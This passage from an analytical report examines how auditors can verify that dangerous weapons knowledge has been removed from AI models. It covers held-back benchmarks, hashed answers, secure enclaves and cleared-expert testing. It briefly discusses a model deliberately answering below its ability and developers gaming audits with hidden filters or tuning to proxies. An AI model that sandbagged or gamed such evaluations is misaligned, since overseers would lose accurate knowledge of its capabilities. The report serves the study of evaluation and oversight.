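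A fall from 75% to 31% is clear even with 122 questions, so the held-back set was big enough to show that most of the knowledge had become inaccessible, though it was too small to show that none was left. Adding more options to each question would help a bit, because guesses would be right less often. With ten options, the margin of error for 122 questions would be 5.3 points. Dropping the options would help more, but someone would then have to read the answers.

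### Nuclear questions from open sources

WMDP could ask about biology that stops short of the most dangerous material because its writers knew what that material was. People without security clearances can't do this for nuclear weapons because they don't know where the classified information begins.

OpenAI ran into this limit with the radiological and nuclear tests it reported in late 2024 and early 2025 in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The card for its deep research tool describes two sets of multiple-choice questions. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering that would also be useful for weapons work. The other has 87 questions that require expert or hands-on knowledge across radiological, nuclear and computational physics. OpenAI relied on unclassified information and acknowledged that, without access to classified information or Restricted Data,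 it couldn't assess any step in weapons development that involves them. It said a comprehensive assessment would require working with the Department of Energy.

This gap is serious for a removal audit because nobody outside government can check the open questions against secret ones, as WMDP did with the 122 questions it held back. A cleared expert could make that comparison but might not be free to tell OpenAI how well the questions matched. Officials can sometimes help without supplying questions, as NNSA has done with a list of risk indicators for nuclear conversations.

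### Newer tests keep more back

The WMDP Benchmark argues that private tests were holding back research, and offers a public one. More recent projects publish their methods and scores but are much more careful with the questions.

Two companies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, ran a trial of 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons with no answer key, so a stolen test file would reveal fewer facts. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes it safer to name real weapons agents, which many benchmarks avoid doing. They also prepared a version with the bacteria blanked out and another with both the bacteria and the places blanked out, so that an evaluator can fill in the details later.

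Using an organism's real name in a test question matters because a model learns from published material, which differs from microbe to microbe. A tightly controlled bacterium may have little open laboratory work but a long published history of use as a weapon, while a common laboratory species may have much laboratory work and little such history. A model might therefore do well on either one and badly on the other. If Ackerman and colleagues are right, an auditor who replaces a dangerous organism with a harmless relative changes what the test measures.

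Leaving out the answer key makes grading slow. Fifteen specialists in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations each rated about 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and how readily a user would accept them. Accuracy averaged 7.3 out of 10, but completeness only 4.8. About 10% of the answers passed the stricter of two warning levels for accuracy, completeness and danger together, and 1% passed the more lenient one. The ratings measure usefulness and risk but don't compare models before and after removal. An auditor could make that comparison by running the same prompts through a filtered and an unfiltered model.

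The paper gives the rating scales, the scoring formulas and the results by category. It doesn't name the model, because the model refused only 8.1% of the prompts after the team had worked to get around its refusals, and the team thought naming it could be an information hazard. The team also identified 124 prompts that drew the most dangerous answers, but didn't list them. With the expert ratings attached, those 124 prompts are probably more sensitive than all the others combined.

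BioTIER, which SecureBio released in 2026, handles access more formally. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts, all written by hand by 15 specialists with doctoral-level expertise and approved by consensus over three rounds. Of these, 249 ask for the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give anyone. Another 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, and a model should answer them only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to the boundary, and a model should always answer them.

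SecureBio published the results for 52 models and a tracker that it plans to update, but it shares the prompts only on request, with AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. According to *BioTIER* (2026), the designers divided biology first into the three risk levels, then into themes and detailed categories, to find and fill gaps. The benchmark's full name, Biological Targeted Information for Exclusion and Refusal, suggests that developers could also use this scheme to decide what to exclude from training data.

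As a test of removal, though, BioTIER has a basic limitation because it measures which prompts a model refuses, not what knowledge the model contains. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts within three months, after Google added refusals to the service customers use to reach the model. There is no reason to think the model itself had lost any knowledge.

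An auditor would also learn little about removal from whether an answer is scored as a refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developer's model, Beam, scored 64.6% on the 398 prompts that a model should refuse to the general public. A jury of three AI models judged the answers, counting an answer as a refusal if it declined the request or gave only general background or safer alternatives. A model that had truly lost the knowledge might pass by giving a vague answer, or fail by making up a confident wrong one.

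The newest of these tests is DualChem, which Scale AI released on October 28, 2026, under an agreement with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on realistic laboratory chemistry that could serve either honest research or a harmful purpose. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. CAISSI and other government experts helped define the scope and topics. The government also chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

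More than 30 leading models averaged about 50% on DualChem, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a model's help and about 48% with it. Models often identified a question's potential for harmful use but answered it anyway. This is a decent argument for removal, since it suggests that developers can't rely on models to refuse. But Sehwag doesn't report testing any model before and after unlearning, so it is unclear whether the questions would detect residual knowledge.

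Scale published the overall results and a description of the topics but kept the questions private. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they get better at the test without getting better at the subject, so the questions had to be ones no model had seen. This stated reason has little to do with weapons. The example Scale gave publicly, about how to synthesize a protein, is quite mild.

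An evaluator may thus withhold a question because it could be dangerous to make public or because it could lose its value once developers have seen it. These reasons call for different restrictions on access. SecureBio's request process keeps BioTIER's prompts from the general public but offers them to AI developers, who are best placed to train a model to pass the test.

### When removal is tuned to the proxy

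The main objection to proxy questions is that a developer may remove what the test measures and leave the real hazard in place. This can happen without cheating, because researchers try many versions of a method and keep the one with the lowest WMDP score, so over time they select for whatever lowers that score. The biology forget set makes this easier because it consists of the papers the questions were based on. Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying on WMDP alone may create a false sense of safety.

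Their best reply is the result on the 122 held-back questions, which is decent evidence for RMU on two models from 2023. It doesn't show whether later methods work, particularly those that other researchers developed while watching the public score.

Another reply is that precursor knowledge is necessary. If nobody can make a certain weapon without understanding a certain technique, a model that doesn't understand the technique can't explain how to make the weapon. This argument is sensible for people, who learn a subject in some kind of order, but weaker for language models, which can repeat a passage about an advanced topic without having mastered the basics. A user could also supply the missing knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use a relevant passage in the prompt.

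The precursor argument also creates a problem for developers. If a filter removes only the dangerous documents and leaves the legitimate research around them, the model will still know the precursors and will fail a proxy test, even though the filter did what a biologist would want. For instance, WMDP includes many questions on viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. An auditor who treats a high proxy score as proof of failure will push developers to remove useful medical knowledge.

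*SciHazard* (2026) also faults WMDP and similar benchmarks for "testing factual recall rather than actionable scenarios". This is a serious fault in a test of how dangerous a model is, but a smaller one in a removal audit, because filtering mostly removes facts. It matters more if the finished product can search the web, since the model may look up removed facts, and a multiple-choice test without tools won't show that. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends testing models as agents, with tools, on tasks that match the successive steps toward causing harm, while keeping information hazards to a minimum.

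Li and colleagues suggest treating a high WMDP score as a reason for closer examination, such as testing by biosecurity experts. They add that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The inference from a low score seems right for a model that nobody has tried to alter, but it is much less safe after unlearning, which deliberately lowers the score. In their experiments, further training on the computer-security forget set brought the WMDP computer-security score back up.

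The most practical answer to tuning is to write new questions after the developer has finished the model. Li and colleagues propose drawing future questions from papers published after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't have memorized the answers. Such questions would suit a test of reasoning but would be useless for checking removal, because a model that never learned the facts would appear to have lost them. A removal auditor needs new questions about facts the model could have learned in training, and the developer mustn't see them in advance. One partial solution is a hashed benchmark, which scrambles the published answers so that people can check an answer without reading it, but the questions remain visible.

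## Keeping the questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the tester

The hashed benchmark uses the same method as password storage. A well-run website stores only a hash of each user's password, which is the output of a function that anyone can compute but nobody can practically reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and checks whether the result matches the stored hash. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed hashing the answers to dangerous exam questions in the same way, so that a developer could check a model's answers against a key that nobody can read.

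The protocol needs a group of experts and an auditor, and it has four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends the auditor the questions with the hashed answers.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote. The experts answer those they can, leave the rest blank, hash their answers and send them back.
3. The auditor throws out any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
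4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text with the hashed answers.

The third step works because identical answers to a question produce identical hashes. The auditor can see that the experts agree without learning their answers, so the auditor doesn't need permission to read them. But every expert sees every question.

Before hashing an answer, the experts combine it with the text of its question, which serves as a cryptographic salt. The same answer to two different questions then produces unrelated hashes. An attacker therefore has to hash a long list of likely answers again for every question, rather than hashing it once and checking the whole benchmark against it.

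Bricman also recommends a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests, each hash takes about a minute on one core of a consumer processor and uses 100 megabytes of memory, which makes it harder to speed up the work with specialized chips.

The answers have to be short and exact, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. Bricman's examples are the standard name of a chemical and its structure in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as text. Even in SMILES, the same molecule can be spelled several ways unless everyone standardizes the spelling in the same way. In a removal audit, a model that gives the right answer in a different spelling gets no credit, so the removal looks more complete than it is.

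### Guessing the answers

An attacker who can't reverse a hash can still hash candidate answers one after another until one matches. This takes at most (number of candidates × time per hash) ÷ number of cores. If the answer to a question is on a list of 10,000 chemical names and each hash takes a minute, trying them all takes about seven days on one core or ten minutes on 1,000 cores. At five cents per core per hour, it costs about $8 either way. Trying every candidate for a benchmark of 200 such questions would take about a day and a half on 1,000 cores and cost less than $1,700.

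A slower hash would help only up to a point, because honest testers have to compute it too. At a minute per hash, a tester with one core would need three hours and 20 minutes to check 200 answers. At an hour per hash, the tester would need more than eight days, while an attacker with 1,000 cores could still try 10,000 candidates in ten hours.

Answers that are hard to guess are a better defense. A four-option question takes at most four guesses, so hashing the answers to a multiple-choice test like WMDP would give little protection. If a question had a million plausible answers, the attacker with 1,000 cores would need about 17 hours to find the right one.

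Language models weaken this defense because they are good at ranking guesses. Bricman points out that a model that usually gets a question wrong may still produce the right answer within 100 attempts. An attacker who tries the model's suggestions first could then finish in 100 minutes on one core. A thorough auditor looking for residual knowledge would also want to sample the model many times per question, so an audit and an attack can be the same computation.

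Bricman answers that the hashes only need to make the attack less attractive than other ways of getting the knowledge. He adds that a model whose guesses quickly lead to the right answer already had some of that knowledge. A removal audit could therefore count the guesses a model needs and compare that number with the count for a model that never learned the subject. This would measure the remaining knowledge more finely than scoring only the first attempt as right or wrong.

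Giving only a total score wouldn't keep the correct answers secret because, as Bricman notes, an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total moved.

The bigger weakness is that the questions stay public. Bricman acknowledges this attention hazard and cites a 2004 report in *The Atlantic* that al-Qaeda took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly voiced concern that such weapons were simple to produce. Scrambling the answers may even make the questions more interesting, since it shows that someone thought the answers worth hiding.

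One of Bricman's remedies is to hide the sensitive questions among many less sensitive ones. If only 10% of the questions are sensitive, however, a model could score 90% without answering any of them correctly, or score 10% by answering only those correctly. Bricman considers both cases extremely unlikely, but the second is still worrying for an auditor because a score of 10% would normally look like a successful removal.

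He also suggests publishing the test in stages, with the right answers to one stage unlocking the questions in the next. That would suit a search for dangerous abilities. In a removal audit, however, a model that had lost the first topic would never reach the second, so the developer couldn't find out whether the model still knew the later topics.

### Proving a score without showing the model

Bricman's protocol doesn't stop a developer from lying about the result. He suggests that this might eventually be fixed with zero-knowledge proofs, which let anyone check that a computation came out as stated without seeing its secret inputs.

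For a test score, the developer would first publish a hash of the model's weights, which identifies them without disclosing them. It would then run the model on the published questions, hash the model's answers and compare them with the published hashes of the correct answers. The proof would certify that the weights matching the first hash scored, say, 26% on those questions. Bricman called the idea speculative in 2023 and thought the tools for it still needed a lot of work.

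Better tools would reduce the computation such proofs require, but proving a test score still wouldn't prove that a model lacks a capability. The score describes only the computation that was run, while a claim that the knowledge is gone covers every prompt and every round of fine-tuning that anyone might try. The developers of Evo 2, for instance, could have truthfully proved that it predicted certain viral sequences badly, but the proof would not have shown how quickly fine-tuning could change that.

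A developer could also run the test with several prompts and prove only the lowest score, unless the auditor fixed the prompt beforehand. The model itself might answer below its ability, which Bricman says his protocol can't detect.

The simple version of a zero-knowledge proof also doesn't give the protection needed here, which is to hide the questions from the developer. It keeps the model's weights secret, but the developer has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof.

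### Secure enclaves

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers both need protection, and that existing methods protect evaluators particularly poorly. Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's online service, where they arrive in plain text. The developer can promise not to keep them. If it kept weapons questions anyway, the test would be spoiled, and the developer's logs would also contain the questions alongside the model's answers.

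Sending the model to the evaluator instead exposes the developer's most valuable property. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), no outside evaluator is known to have received a leading model's unprotected weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

A third place to run the test is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that neither the evaluator nor the developer can look inside while it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key, uses it to scramble everything the enclave keeps in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. A cloud company employee who read the memory from outside should find only scrambled data.

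Encryption does little to protect the questions if the software inside the enclave copies them and sends them to the developer. Each side therefore needs to check what is running, which attestation lets them do. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the basic firmware up to the test program, and signs a report of the hashes with a private key derived from its burned-in secrets. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The person checking supplies a random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup, which ties the encrypted connection to that enclave.

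A signed hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so Trask and colleagues want reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. Either side can do this or ask someone it trusts. Even one honest person who gets a different result can expose the substitution by publishing it. The lowest layers, made by Intel or AMD, are closed-source, so both sides have to trust the chipmaker for those.

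These protections shield a customer from the company that owns the computer, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. In Trask and colleagues' design, both sides approve the code before it runs, and each uploads its secrets only after checking the attestation. The parties also decide in advance who gets the results. Whichever side starts the enclave can switch it off but gets no other privileges.

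The code may also be secret, because a developer's program for running its model can contain trade secrets and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. They reason that a program built entirely from local arithmetic cannot leak the questions.

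That is a sensible protection against leaks, but it doesn't prevent cheating. Using only local arithmetic, a developer could hide a filter in the blacked-out code that recognizes weapons questions and replaces the model's answers with vague ones. Such a filter might be a legitimate part of the product in an ordinary safety test, but in a removal audit it would make a model that still had the knowledge appear to have lost it. An auditor should probably insist on reading all the code that affects the model's answers, or on running the weights with standard open software.

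### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

In 2024 UK AISI and Anthropic tried out the method with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data its users can't see. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the government's questions.

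The two organizations set up servers and connected them to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support enclaves. A researcher wrote the test using a fake model and dataset in the same format as the real ones. Both organizations then reviewed and signed the code. The enclave fetched the real model and dataset, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

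With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave, so the two accounts may be measuring different things. The test put only five questions to GPT-2, so neither figure indicates how long a full audit would take.

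The trial showed that a government body and an AI company could agree on a computation and carry it out together, but it did not keep everything secret. Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could see the evaluation code, though not the dataset. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but wouldn't be with an unreleased model.

The hardware also has a history of security flaws. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list earlier attacks on enclaves, including some that deliberately caused faults in the chip and others that inferred secrets from side effects of its operation. They argue that finding these flaws helped the technology mature. That seems fair, but some of these attacks are easiest for someone with physical access to the machine, so it matters who owns the building that houses it.

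### Gemini and the private prompts

On August 27, 2026, Google announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. It evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. Google's researchers present the trial mainly as a way to keep test questions out of training data, but they also mention sensitive government evaluations (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

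There were two tests. In the one closest to a removal audit, AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' safety claims, used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests that the industry consortium MLCommons created. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, along with other subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore.

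For the AILuminate test, the partners used a single NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud, alongside an Intel processor with encrypted memory. Google's weights and AVERI's prompts entered the enclave over encrypted connections. AVERI held the keys to the prompts and the outputs, and its staff judged the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and that the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

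*Double Blind Evals* reports neither scores nor the number of prompts AVERI used, so it provides evidence about the arrangement but not about Gemini. Like BioTIER, AILuminate tests which requests a model will comply with rather than the knowledge it contains.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge shortcomings in the trial, two of which concern Google's role. They had planned to run the model using only open-source components or approved functions. Rebuilding Gemini that way required too much engineering work, so the enclave ran some proprietary Google code that nobody outside Google had inspected. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds because doing so requires private signing keys.

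Google was therefore the developer, the cloud provider, the supplier of uninspected code and part of the system that checked the code. An enclave is meant to remove the need to trust the computer's owner, but here the owner was also the company whose model was being tested. There is no sign that Google abused this position. The arrangement probably protects well against accidents, such as an engineer's log file ending up in training data, which is a realistic worry, but less well against a developer determined to cheat. An auditor could improve it quite cheaply by renting the enclave from a competitor of the developer and having someone else verify the attestation.

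Model size is a harder problem. The H100 in the trial had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, which would take at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues expect leading models to need clusters of many machines. Encrypting the connections between the chips is not enough, because the timing of the traffic could still reveal something about the model, according to the account of the 2024 trial.

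Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, which the enclave slows by less than 5%. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser.

The US government is also interested. In March 2026, CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. In *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, lists national security among the reasons a model or benchmark might have to stay confidential. The agreement covers research into methods and doesn't commit anyone to an audit.

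### Giving both secrets to a trusted host

In a much simpler arrangement, the developer gives the model and the evaluator gives the questions to an organization they both trust. That organization runs the test, reports the result and deletes the model and the questions. Nobody has to rewrite the model's software or approve a list of functions.

NIST began offering something like this in July 2026. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a closed test environment with NIST as a "neutral 3rd party". Data providers submit private datasets with a task to perform on them, and model providers submit models. The model providers never see the data, and the data providers get measurements of how well leading models do on it. NIST wants to accept data whose owners would rather not distribute it publicly, and a held-back question set fits that description quite well.

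AITE is currently far from weapons work. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, which involve controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking human genome variants, and recognizing public safety events in images. The program launched with results from one example model, and NIST plans to accept very few outside tests and models in the first phase.

It is also unclear how sensitive the data can be. The road map lists adequate security for controlled but unclassified information as a goal for the finished platform, but NIST's *AITE FAQs* says that NIST will already treat submitted data and models as such. Perhaps NIST protects everything it receives at that level but isn't ready to accept data that agencies have formally designated as controlled. An evaluator with dangerous biology questions should get a written answer on this before sending them. Neither document offers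 a place for classified questions, which rules out nuclear secrets.

Another obstacle is that NIST posts each model's name and scores on a public leaderboard. This is a benefit for most tests, but the result of a removal audit can itself be an information hazard.

A host also creates a new target. An intruder there could get both the questions and the model, plus the model's answers and perhaps the experts' grades, whereas someone who breaks into the evaluator's computers gets only questions and someone who breaks into the developer's gets only a model. The host can't easily prove that it has deleted all its copies, either. Running the tests in enclaves on the host's own machines would reduce both problems, because the host's administrators couldn't read the data and each enclave would destroy its key on shutdown. But it would require most of the code review that using a host was meant to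 avoid.

### What a removal audit needs from the machine

Most of these measures are unnecessary for a model that anyone can download, because the auditor can run it on a private computer without showing the developer the questions. Mutual secrecy matters for models that developers keep to themselves, and for open-weight models in the weeks before release. An audit of an open-weight model is most useful during those weeks, since the developer can still decide not to release it.

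| Method | Attempts to retrain the model | Access to its internals | Experts reading free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed benchmark | Only by someone who already has the weights | Only by someone who already has the weights | No, since answers must match exactly |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Could certify attempts the developer chose to make | Could certify a fixed measurement in principle | No |
| Secure enclave | Yes, with both sides' approval and enough chips | Yes, through approved code | Yes, if the evaluator may take the text out |
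| Trusted host | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the host may show them the text |

Nobody has reported a retraining attempt inside an enclave as part of a double-blind evaluation, though nothing in the method rules it out. One advantage is that the restored model would exist only in encrypted memory and would be erased when the machine shut down. The forget set the auditor used for retraining could be erased with it.

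Memory is the first practical problem. The 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* needs about 14 gigabytes to run at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one H100. Training it in the usual way takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 110 gigabytes, which is too much for one H100. Methods that train only a small part of the model would fit, but the auditor would then be testing a weaker attack.

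Approval is the other problem, because retraining involves a lot of trial and error. In the 2024 trial, human coordination took about 27 minutes for one small test. At that rate, an auditor who needed separate approval for each of 50 training settings would spend more than 22 hours on calls. It would be better for both sides to approve one program that tries all the settings automatically. This would work well for routine attempts, but not for a researcher who sees a run fail and wants to try something unplanned. The developer would also see the recovery method unless the auditor redacted it, and could then strengthen the model against that method alone.

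Tests that need access to a model's internals raise similar issues. Trask and colleagues list several kinds of test for which evaluators often need the weights, such as reading or changing a model's internal activity and measuring the probability it assigns to each word. Removal audits use some of these techniques, for example in the readout that Wei and colleagues fitted to Evo 2 and the harder test format in *Deep Ignorance*. An enclave could run both and release only the final scores. The developer would still have to check that the approved program couldn't leak parts of the model in its results. That check is easy when the result is a single percentage and much harder when it is a large file of measurements.

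The auditor also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the public will get. Beers and Toner mention protection against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one as a possible future feature. A simple version should already work for open-weight models. The enclave hashes the weights it tests, the auditor publishes the hash, and after the release anyone can hash the downloaded file and compare. A developer that changed anything after the audit, even for a good reason, would have to explain the difference. This check doesn't work for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because outsiders have no file to hash.

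Enclaves help least with free-text answers. The AILuminate test kept the responses from Google, but AVERI's staff had to decrypt and read them, so the transcript left the enclave and went to the evaluator. That is appropriate if the evaluator has better security and more suitable readers than the developer, but a small nonprofit may have neither. An AI model could grade the answers inside the enclave so that no text left it, but the model would need either the dangerous knowledge or an answer key, and someone would have to check its grades against an expert's.

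Keeping the answers from the developer also prevents the developer from disputing the grading. If an auditor reports residual knowledge, the developer will want to see at least a few of the answers, partly to fix the model and partly to check that the auditor didn't mistake confident but wrong answers for expertise. The two sides should agree before the test on who may see answers and how many they may see.

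Encryption probably doesn't solve the legal problem for questions about nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's network rules for Restricted Data seem to exclude a commercial cloud, even if its owner can't read the data. The questions would have to stay in an approved facility, where the model would be run and cleared experts would read its answers.

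## How cleared experts test a model in a secure facility

The best-documented example of this arrangement is NNSA's testing of Anthropic's Claude models, which began in 2024. NNSA could supply cleared experts, so the questions could extend into Restricted Data. NNSA tested ordinary commercial models, not models from which knowledge had been removed, and the two organizations then built a filter that flags worrying conversations. A nuclear removal audit would need most of the same steps, plus several that this testing didn't require.

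### From secret testing to a conversation filter

Classified questions can't leave an approved network, but a developer can copy its model onto that network. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. It told Axios it believed no leading model had run in a top secret environment before. NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that June. The pilot ran until February 2025. In its safety document for the later Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024, so the agreement may have come a couple of months before the first tests.

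The testing was red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff did this for a year. Red-teamers usually choose their questions as they go instead of following a fixed list, so an expert who gets a half-right answer can ask about the other half. This makes red-teaming good for finding problems but poor for comparing two models, since no two conversations go the same way.

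Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own and doesn't publish NNSA's results. NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance", so the company may know roughly how Claude did without knowing which answers worried the experts.

Feedback to the developer is kept this vague because confirming that a particular answer was correct could reveal a secret. The developer can put the same question to its own copy of the model and read the answer. An overall score is much safer, but if it is bad, the developer has almost nothing to work with.

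NNSA found a partial way around this. It drew on the year of testing to write a list of risk indicators, signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories.

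NNSA and Anthropic could not show each other their best evidence for checking the classifier, because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used synthetic prompts instead. NNSA supplied examples, which Anthropic used to generate test prompts, some meant to be harmful and others harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. The team then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

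In this exchange, NNSA judged questions. Telling a company that a question is worrying reveals something about which subjects are sensitive, but much less than telling it that an answer is correct. A removal audit can't avoid the riskier disclosure, because its result depends on whether the model's answers are correct.

### What the scores do and don't measure

In preliminary testing, 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct. It raised no false alarms and detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that it labeled the remaining 5.2% as benign.

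If missed harmful prompts were the only errors, these figures also imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because 5.2% of that share must equal the overall error rate of 3.8%. With 300 prompts, that would be about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones. Zero false positives is an encouraging result, but the sample is small, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.7% would still get through 80 harmless prompts without a mistake one time in 20.

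The false-alarm rate matters more in real use, where harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag about ten harmless conversations for every harmful one.

After Anthropic began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was an accidental blind test, though deliberately alarming prompts are probably easy to detect. Anthropic reports that the classifier works well in practice but gives no detection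 or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

It also doesn't report whether the published scores came from prompts the team had already used to adjust the classifier. If they did, the scores probably make the classifier look slightly better than it is.

None of this measures Claude's nuclear knowledge. A question about weapon design is worrying whether or not the model answers it correctly, so a classifier could work perfectly on a model with no nuclear knowledge.

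However, the indicators might help with knowledge removal, because a developer could try them on training documents instead of conversations. A miss would then be more serious. A filter with the same 5.2% miss rate would leave 5,200 of every 100,000 dangerous documents in the training data. Documents also differ a lot from chats, so the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

### Khlaaf's objection

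Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has a background in nuclear safety. She considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theater. She argues in the summary published by the institute that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

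Her argument is about the classifier, but it poses at least as much of a problem for a test. If cleared experts question a model and find nothing, the developer may wrongly credit its safeguards or its filter. The experts may have correctly shown that the knowledge is missing, but if the model never had it, the filter did nothing. Or the model may have the knowledge and the experts failed to draw it out.

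Anthropic has a decent reply to the objection that Claude presumably never saw classified documents. Claude may still be able to produce classified information, because public facts can reveal a secret when combined. Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work under the Atomic Energy Act. It therefore seems reasonable to check whether a model trained on much of the internet can do the same.

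The classifier might also be useful with a model that lacks weapons knowledge, because it can identify a user who is trying to build a weapon. That would be a reason to watch the user, but Khlaaf could fairly answer that it isn't evidence of how dangerous Claude is.

Anyone deciding whether to trust a removal method needs to know whether the model lost the dangerous knowledge or never had it, even though the difference doesn't affect public safety on the day of the test. If a filter wasn't the reason the model lacked the knowledge, the filter may fail on the next model, whose training data could include much more of the dangerous material.

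### Why the test needs a model that knows the answers

How much a clean result proves depends on how likely the test was to find the knowledge if it was there. Call that chance d, and let p be the auditor's estimate, before the test, that the model has the knowledge. After the experts find nothing, the estimate should fall to:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If an auditor starts with a 50% estimate that the model still has the knowledge, and the test would catch that knowledge nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the estimate to 9%. If the test would catch it two times out of ten, the estimate falls only to 44%. An outsider who reads that "NNSA found nothing" cannot tell which case applies.

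Experimental scientists use a positive control to check that a test can detect what it is meant to detect. A laboratory testing water for a bacterium also tests a sample to which it has added the bacterium, and if that sample comes back clean, something is wrong with the test. The equivalent in a removal audit is a control model that the auditor knows contains the weapons knowledge. The experts put the same questions to this model and the audited one without being told which is which. Finding no such knowledge in the audited model is evidence of removal only if the experts do find it in the control model.

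The obvious control is the same model without the removal. O'Brien and colleagues used their unfiltered model this way, and its higher score on WMDP showed that the filter had made a difference. This comparison works for knowledge that is in ordinary training data, but it may not work for nuclear secrets, because the unfiltered model may not know them either. If both versions fail the experts' questions, the auditor cannot tell whether the removal worked, and Khlaaf's objection still applies.

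A control model that is certain to contain the secrets would have to be trained on them, most directly by fine-tuning on classified documents. Testing it would settle whether the questions work, but the model would also be a file that contains weapon secrets and, unlike technical reports, can explain them to a beginner.

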